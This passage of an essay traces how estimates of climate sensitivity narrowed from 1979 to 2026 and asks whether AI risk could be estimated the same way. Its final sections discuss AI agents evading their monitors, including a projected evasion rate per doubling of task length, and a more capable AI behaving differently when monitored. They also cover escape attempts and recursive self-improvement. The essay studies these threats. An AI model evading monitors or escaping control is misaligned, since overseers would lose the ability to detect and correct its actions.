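Better knowledge of the feedbacks shortens this tail only slowly. If the standard deviation of *f* is 0.20, the formula gives a 16% chance of more than 8°C and an 18% chance of between 4.5°C and 8°C. Halving the standard deviation to 0.10 cuts the chance of more than 8°C to 2% but leaves the chance of between 4.5°C and 8°C at 18%. Roe and Baker therefore expected little change in the next report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They were right about that report, which came out in 2013.

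Probabilities at the far end of the tail are less reliable than those in the middle of the distribution. A bell curve gives a small probability to values of *f* above 1, where the formula makes no physical sense, and Roe and Armour (2011) cite several researchers who doubt that the distribution is so lopsided. However, people who disagree about sensitivity can find out why they disagree. In one set of models that Roe and Baker discuss, water vapour and related effects contribute 0.31 to *f*, clouds 0.22, and ice and snow 0.09. If the errors in these figures are independent, clouds account for nearly 90% of the variance in *f*. Carlsmith's reviewers could also trace their disagreement to particular steps, but nobody can measure those steps directly, as scientists can measure clouds by satellite.

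### How the range narrowed

In 1979 about ten scientists met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, under the meteorologist Jule Charney. Their report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), put the most probable warming near 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. They had results from two modelling groups. Syukuro Manabe's group got about 2°C, and James Hansen's got about 4°C. Manabe later recalled that Charney simply added a half-degree margin at each end.

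In 1979, Charney's group gave a range of 1.5–4.5°C for climate sensitivity but no probability that the true value lay inside it. In 2013 the IPCC gave the same range and called it "likely", which in its vocabulary means a probability of at least 66%. That left up to about a one-in-three chance that the true value lay outside the range.

The range finally narrowed when Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, combined studies of clouds and other feedbacks with temperature records since the nineteenth century and reconstructions of past climates. They calculated how probable this evidence would be for each possible value of climate sensitivity, then applied Bayes's rule.

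If each of the three kinds of evidence favoured 3°C over 1.5°C by 5 to 1, together they would favour it by 125 to 1 if the three were independent. If two of them depended on the same mistaken assumption, the combined ratio might be only 25 to 1 or less. Sherwood and colleagues therefore checked for shared errors, and also calculated how the result would change if they left out one kind of evidence entirely.

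"An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence" found that a sensitivity below 2°C is hard to reconcile with any of its three lines of evidence. The strongest evidence against a sensitivity above 4.5°C is how much the Earth cooled in the last ice age, because a very sensitive climate should have cooled more. The IPCC also used temperature records and past climates to set one-sided limits, since evidence that rules out low values may do little to constrain high ones. In 2021, it narrowed its likely range to 2.5–4°C.

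### Two new estimates, in opposite directions

Cooper, Armour and colleagues have since lowered the upper end in *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming* (2026). They studied a warm period in the Pliocene, about three million years ago, when the air contained about as much carbon dioxide as it does now. New reconstructions suggest the Earth was then about 4.1°C warmer than before the industrial revolution, roughly a degree more than scientists had thought. On its face, this implies that climate sensitivity is high.

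Greenhouse gases, smaller ice sheets and other differences added about 3.9 watts per square metre of heating to the Pliocene Earth. The planet warmed until it lost enough extra heat to space to balance this. It lost about 1 more watt for each degree of warming. At that rate, doubling carbon dioxide, which adds about 4 watts, would cause about 4°C of warming. But the smaller ice sheets and different landscape concentrated the Pliocene warming in places such as the Southern Ocean, where it thinned the low clouds that reflect sunlight. Cooper and colleagues estimate that without this effect the Earth would lose another 0.37 watts per degree, so doubling carbon dioxide would cause warming of 4 divided by 1.37, or about 2.9°C. In their full calculation, the warming from doubled carbon dioxide that best fits the Pliocene evidence falls from 3.7°C to 2.7°C.

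| Assessment | Best estimate | Range with about a 66% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Charney's group, 1979 | about 3°C | 1.5–4.5°C, with no stated probability |
| IPCC, 2007 | about 3°C | 2–4.5°C |
| IPCC, 2013 | none | 1.5–4.5°C |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | about 3°C | 2.6–3.9°C |
| IPCC, 2021 | 3°C | 2.5–4°C |
| Cooper and colleagues, 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.4–3.4°C |

Starting opinions about climate sensitivity still affect the result slightly. Cooper and colleagues' best estimate rose from 2.8°C to 3.1°C when they began by treating every sensitivity from 0 to 20°C as equally probable. With the Pliocene evidence alone, the same starting assumption gives a 90% range of 1.9–12.9°C, so it took several kinds of evidence to reduce its influence to a few tenths of a degree.

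Other new evidence suggests more warming. *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* (Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) estimates the transient response, the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year for about 70 years. This is lower than climate sensitivity because the oceans take centuries to warm. The IPCC had put the transient response at 1.2–2.4°C, partly because models that warmed faster did not match recent temperatures. Gyuleva and colleagues argue that natural variations, particularly in the Pacific, had temporarily held those temperatures down. After correcting for this and adding satellite measurements of the heat entering and leaving the atmosphere, they get 1.9–2.6°C.

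Their central figure is about 25% higher than the IPCC's, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *العلماء «قللوا من تقدير» تأثيرات الاحتباس الحراري العالمي* reports, though Gyuleva wants confirmation from other sources before being fully confident. Frontiers Planet Prize's *Constraints on low climate sensitivity models* also finds that many high-sensitivity models fit the satellite record well. But Boardman (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, repeated the older temperature method with data up to 2024 and got about 1.8°C, only slightly higher than before.

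Cooper's and Gyuleva's teams measured different things, so both could be right, but that would be a little surprising. Gyuleva's 2.25°C and Cooper's 2.8°C together imply that about 80% of the eventual warming has happened by the time carbon dioxide doubles, while the IPCC's central figures imply about 60%. If either team is wrong, the error is probably a fraction of a degree, and more years of satellite data should help to find it. Estimates of P(doom) differ by factors of thousands, and no comparable measurements are expected.

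### What climate scientists still have to judge

Sherwood and colleagues call expert judgement "unavoidable". Researchers have to decide how far to trust each kind of evidence and how much error to allow for effects that nobody has thought of. These decisions matter most for estimates of the chance of very high climate sensitivity. A summary by members of the team, published on Skeptical Science, puts the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C at 6–18%, a threefold range.

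If a fifth of all climate models gave more than 4.5°C of warming, the chance of that much warming would not necessarily be 20%, because the models are not a random sample of possible climates. Research groups borrow one another's code, adjust their models to match the same observations, and may all make the same mistake about clouds or the Pacific. Suppose four versions of one model give 5°C and six unrelated models give 3°C. The plain average is 3.8°C, but counting the four versions as one model lowers it to about 3.3°C. Gyuleva and colleagues weight models by family for this reason. The 241 language models whose estimates agreed on a 10% risk from AI had a similar problem, and their answers can't be checked against observations as climate models can.

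The IPCC also has to put its judgements into words that hundreds of authors will use in the same way. Its scale, part of which appears in the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, includes these terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
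| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC rates its confidence in a finding separately from the finding's probability, from very low to very high, according to how good the evidence is and how well experts agree. For climate sensitivity, it gave a "very likely" range of 2°C (high confidence) to 5°C (medium confidence). This implies about a 5% chance that the true value is below 2°C and about a 5% chance that it is above 5°C, but the IPCC was less confident in the upper limit.

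This is a good way to report a number without hiding doubts about the method behind it, but a reader who needs one probability for a decision has no rule for combining "5%" with "medium confidence". The formula that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg proposed for flawed arguments can combine them, but only if someone estimates how likely the flaw is.

### Warming depends on what people do

How hot it will be in 2100 depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit as well as on climate sensitivity. The IPCC's 2021 report uses five main emissions scenarios, each based on a story about population, technology and policy. According to Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A*, warming by 2100 ranges from potentially less than 1.5°C to more than 4°C across these scenarios. The IPCC treats the scenarios as plausible futures and doesn't assign them probabilities.

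Climate scientists share probabilities for warming that are conditional on an emissions scenario. For a middle scenario, Cooper and colleagues put warming by the end of the century at 2.5°C, with a two-thirds chance of between 2.1°C and 2.9°C. To get an overall probability, someone has to judge how likely each scenario is. In an invented example, the chance of more than 3°C is 10% if emissions are moderate and 85% if they are high. A person who gives the high scenario a 10% probability should put the overall chance at about 18%, while a person who gives it 50% should put it at about 48%, even if they agree about the physical science.

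The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued in 2001 that emissions scenarios should come with probabilities, because policymakers would otherwise make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that such probabilities could not be supported, because human societies don't allow repeated experiments or independent observations. People who plan sea walls need some idea of which scenario is more likely, but the probability of high emissions depends partly on how governments respond to the forecast.

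Scenarios also go out of date as people make decisions. According to Mediafax's *Până când va fi locuibil Pământul. Cercetătorii au un răspuns îngrijorător*, researchers preparing the next set have lowered the 2100 warming in their highest scenario from 4.5°C to 3.5°C because renewable energy has become cheaper and climate policies have begun to work. They present 3.5°C as the highest plausible figure, not a forecast, and reaching it would require countries to abandon their present policies.

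### From warming to collapse

Scientists agree even less about catastrophe than about temperature. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), the risk researcher Luke Kemp and ten colleagues complained that scientists had neglected the worst outcomes, including the collapse of societies and human extinction. They wanted research on how warming might cause mass deaths and how one crisis might set off others. For example, heat and drought could ruin harvests in several countries at once, and the food shortages could lead to riots or war.

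Each link in that chain depends on trade, governments and luck, and no equation like 1.2/(1 − *f*) connects them. Kemp and colleagues offered a research programme instead of a probability. Critics replied that climate researchers had already spent too much time on implausibly high emissions. They may be right, but a study of what 5°C of warming would do to crops doesn't estimate the chance that a society will collapse.

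Estimates of the damage from severe warming can depend heavily on the formula used. William Nordhaus's widely used economic model relied on a formula based on studies of modest temperature rises. In 2012, the economist Martin Weitzman proposed a formula that gives nearly the same damage at 2°C but much more at higher temperatures.

| Warming | Loss of economic output, Nordhaus | Loss of economic output, Weitzman |
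|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 4°C | 4% | 9% |
| 6°C | 8% | 50% |
| 12°C | 26% | 99% |

No data on warming of 2°C could distinguish between the two formulas. Weitzman chose his figure for 12°C because other researchers had calculated that this much warming would make the regions where most people live unbearably hot for at least part of the year. On that evidence, a loss of only a quarter of output seems much too low, but the exact figures of 50% and 99% were his own judgement.

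Weitzman argued in 2009 that the tail of extreme warming could dominate the calculation of expected loss. Suppose each extra degree is half as probable as the last but does three times as much damage. Each degree then adds one and a half times as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total grows without limit. Weitzman called a more general version of this result the "dismal theorem". Nordhaus replied that it depends on special assumptions about the tail and the size of the worst losses. Damage has to stop growing at some point, since people cannot lose more than everything. The total is then finite, but it depends on where we cut off the tail and what value we put on human survival, and climate models can't determine either.

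The philosopher Toby Ord therefore had to use his own judgement when he estimated, in *The Precipice* (2020), the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe within a century. He put it at about 1 in 1,000. That is the same kind of credence as P(doom), even though the climate is one of the most carefully studied physical systems in the world. Governments had agreed on the precautionary rule in the climate convention without waiting for a better figure.

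### Could AI risk have scenarios?

If climate scientists can't give an overall probability of catastrophe, AI researchers probably shouldn't aim for one first. They could try to estimate the risk under particular choices, such as the chance that people lose control of AI by 2040 if developers follow one set of safety rules, and the chance if they follow another.

Climate modellers can do this fairly cleanly because they can describe what people do as a list of emissions and feed it into a physical model. Clouds respond to the gases in the air, whatever the reasons for emitting them. AI safety work can't be separated from AI development in this way, because developers make their systems controllable partly to sell them. A usable AI scenario would therefore have to specify both how fast abilities improve and what safety work is done, including which systems companies monitor, how long they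 test them, and who can order a shutdown. Modellers could then compare whole scenarios without needing a baseline with no safety work.

Researchers would also need to know what effect the safety work has, and records of which safety measures companies chose may mislead them. If developers monitor their most dangerous models most closely, those models may still have more incidents, and a careless analyst could conclude that monitoring does harm. Researchers could avoid this error by running the same model on the same tasks with and without the monitor. That would work for today's agents, but it would not show how a much more capable AI would react to the monitor. Climate scientists don't face this problem, because clouds don't change their behaviour when satellites observe them.

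### What would play the part of sensitivity

A model of AI risk would need a quantity that researchers could estimate in several independent ways, as they do with climate sensitivity. One candidate is how much more often agents evade their monitors each time the length of task they can handle doubles, with the monitors unchanged. If agents now evade monitoring once in a million runs, ten doublings would raise the rate to 58 in a million with a multiplier of 1.5 per doubling, or 1,024 in a million with a multiplier of 2. At one doubling every four months, this would take just over three years. A modest disagreement about a measurable multiplier would become an 18-fold disagreement about the future evasion rate, which is still much smaller than the usual disagreement about P(doom).

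The multiplier might not stay constant, though. According to the threshold theory, training and monitoring work until AI becomes too capable for people to check. Climate sensitivity isn't perfectly constant either: Cooper and colleagues warn that losing the West Antarctic Ice Sheet could activate feedbacks like those that amplified warming in the Pliocene. Scientists know about those feedbacks because the Earth has been much warmer and much colder before, but they have no comparable record of past civilisations building advanced AI.

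Another candidate is the feedback from AI that helps build better AI, to which the climate formula itself could apply. Suppose each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce *f* further improvements of the same size. The total is then 1/(1 − *f*) times the original improvement, which is five times if *f* is 0.8 and ten times if it is 0.9. If *f* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and progress would continue until something else, such as a shortage of chips, slowed it. The Earth's long history of fairly stable climates is good evidence that the climate's *f* is below 1. AI research has no such history, and its *f* could change as machines take over more of the work.

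Agreement on this number would help people forecast how much time they have, which is a large part of the dispute. They still wouldn't know whether the resulting AI would be safe. For both candidates, people would also need a counterpart to Weitzman's damage formula to estimate how often an escape or a sudden advance ends in permanent loss of control.

### Whether a panel can create agreement

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC report. Yoshua Bengio led 96 experts in writing the first full edition, published in January 2025. Its advisory panel was nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The report collects the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what might go wrong. It reports that some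 experts consider loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and others consider it fairly unlikely but serious enough to need attention.

That is an accurate description of the field, but it gives a government very little to calculate with. The rest of the report is more useful because officials can learn from it which findings rest on good evidence. The experts also broadly agreed that the risk of releasing a model openly should be judged by how much it adds to the risk from technology people can already get, though they disagreed about how large that added risk is.

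Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, thinks AI needs more than the report, which summarises evidence and identifies existing agreement. In Bommasani's view, no organisation was working to create new agreement, and the paper proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, should do so. More than 16,000 people from many countries and branches of the field attended in 2024, so a consensus formed there would be hard to dismiss as the opinion of a small group. NeurIPS could start with a permanent working group, a special track for papers, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after.

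Much of the proposal borrows from the IPCC. Governments and organisations nominate its experts, who seek agreement through long discussion rather than voting. If they can't agree, they say so in calibrated language or describe the competing interpretations. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which gives them a reason to accept the result. The scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the evidence.

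NeurIPS would find some of this difficult because it depends heavily on money from the AI industry, which has an interest in what regulators believe. Bommasani thinks rules on conflicts of interest could manage the problem, as they do in peer review. I am less sure, because a biased consensus could affect a law rather than a single paper. The United Nations has since created its own scientific panel on AI, which depends less on companies but more on governments.

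Bommasani responds to people who think AI researchers disagree too much by arguing that climate scientists also disagreed strongly and reached consensus only through sustained effort. But when Charney's group met, its members already shared the basic physics and had two working models, so they could argue about whether warming would be nearer 2°C or 4°C. The IPCC was set up nine years later. Its procedures helped scientists state what they agreed on, but the range narrowed only when better evidence on clouds, recent warming and ice ages became available. AI researchers would be setting up a panel before they had a comparable shared theory and working models, and the 2022 forecasting tournament suggests that months of discussion alone won't make their estimates of extinction risk converge.

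Aiming for consensus can also lead a report to neglect the worst cases. Bommasani acknowledges the criticism that IPCC reports concentrate on expected outcomes, where authors can agree on numbers, and may play down extreme ones. For AI, experts disagree most about the extreme outcomes. A panel that published only what everyone accepted might cover fraud at length but barely mention extinction, and a reader could mistake the omission for evidence that extinction is unlikely.

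The paper's own examples are more modest. One is which tests of AI models are good enough for regulators to rely on. The European Union's AI Act requires evaluations that reflect "the state of the art", which is as unsettled for evaluations as for risk models. The other is where to set the thresholds that decide which models a law covers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, set its threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training. A panel could make progress on both questions without a common theory of misalignment, much as toxicologists agreed on how to scale doses from rats to people.

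The panel could also agree on definitions, a small set of scenarios and what to measure in each. Then it could publish conditional findings in the IPCC's style. For example, it might report that a certain monitor very likely catches nine in ten escape attempts on ten-hour tasks (high confidence), and that nobody can yet say how it would perform on thousand-hour tasks. If the panel instead averaged its members' credences and announced a 5% risk of extinction, many readers would treat the figure like the 3°C estimate of climate sensitivity, although a different choice of members could have produced 1% or 20%.
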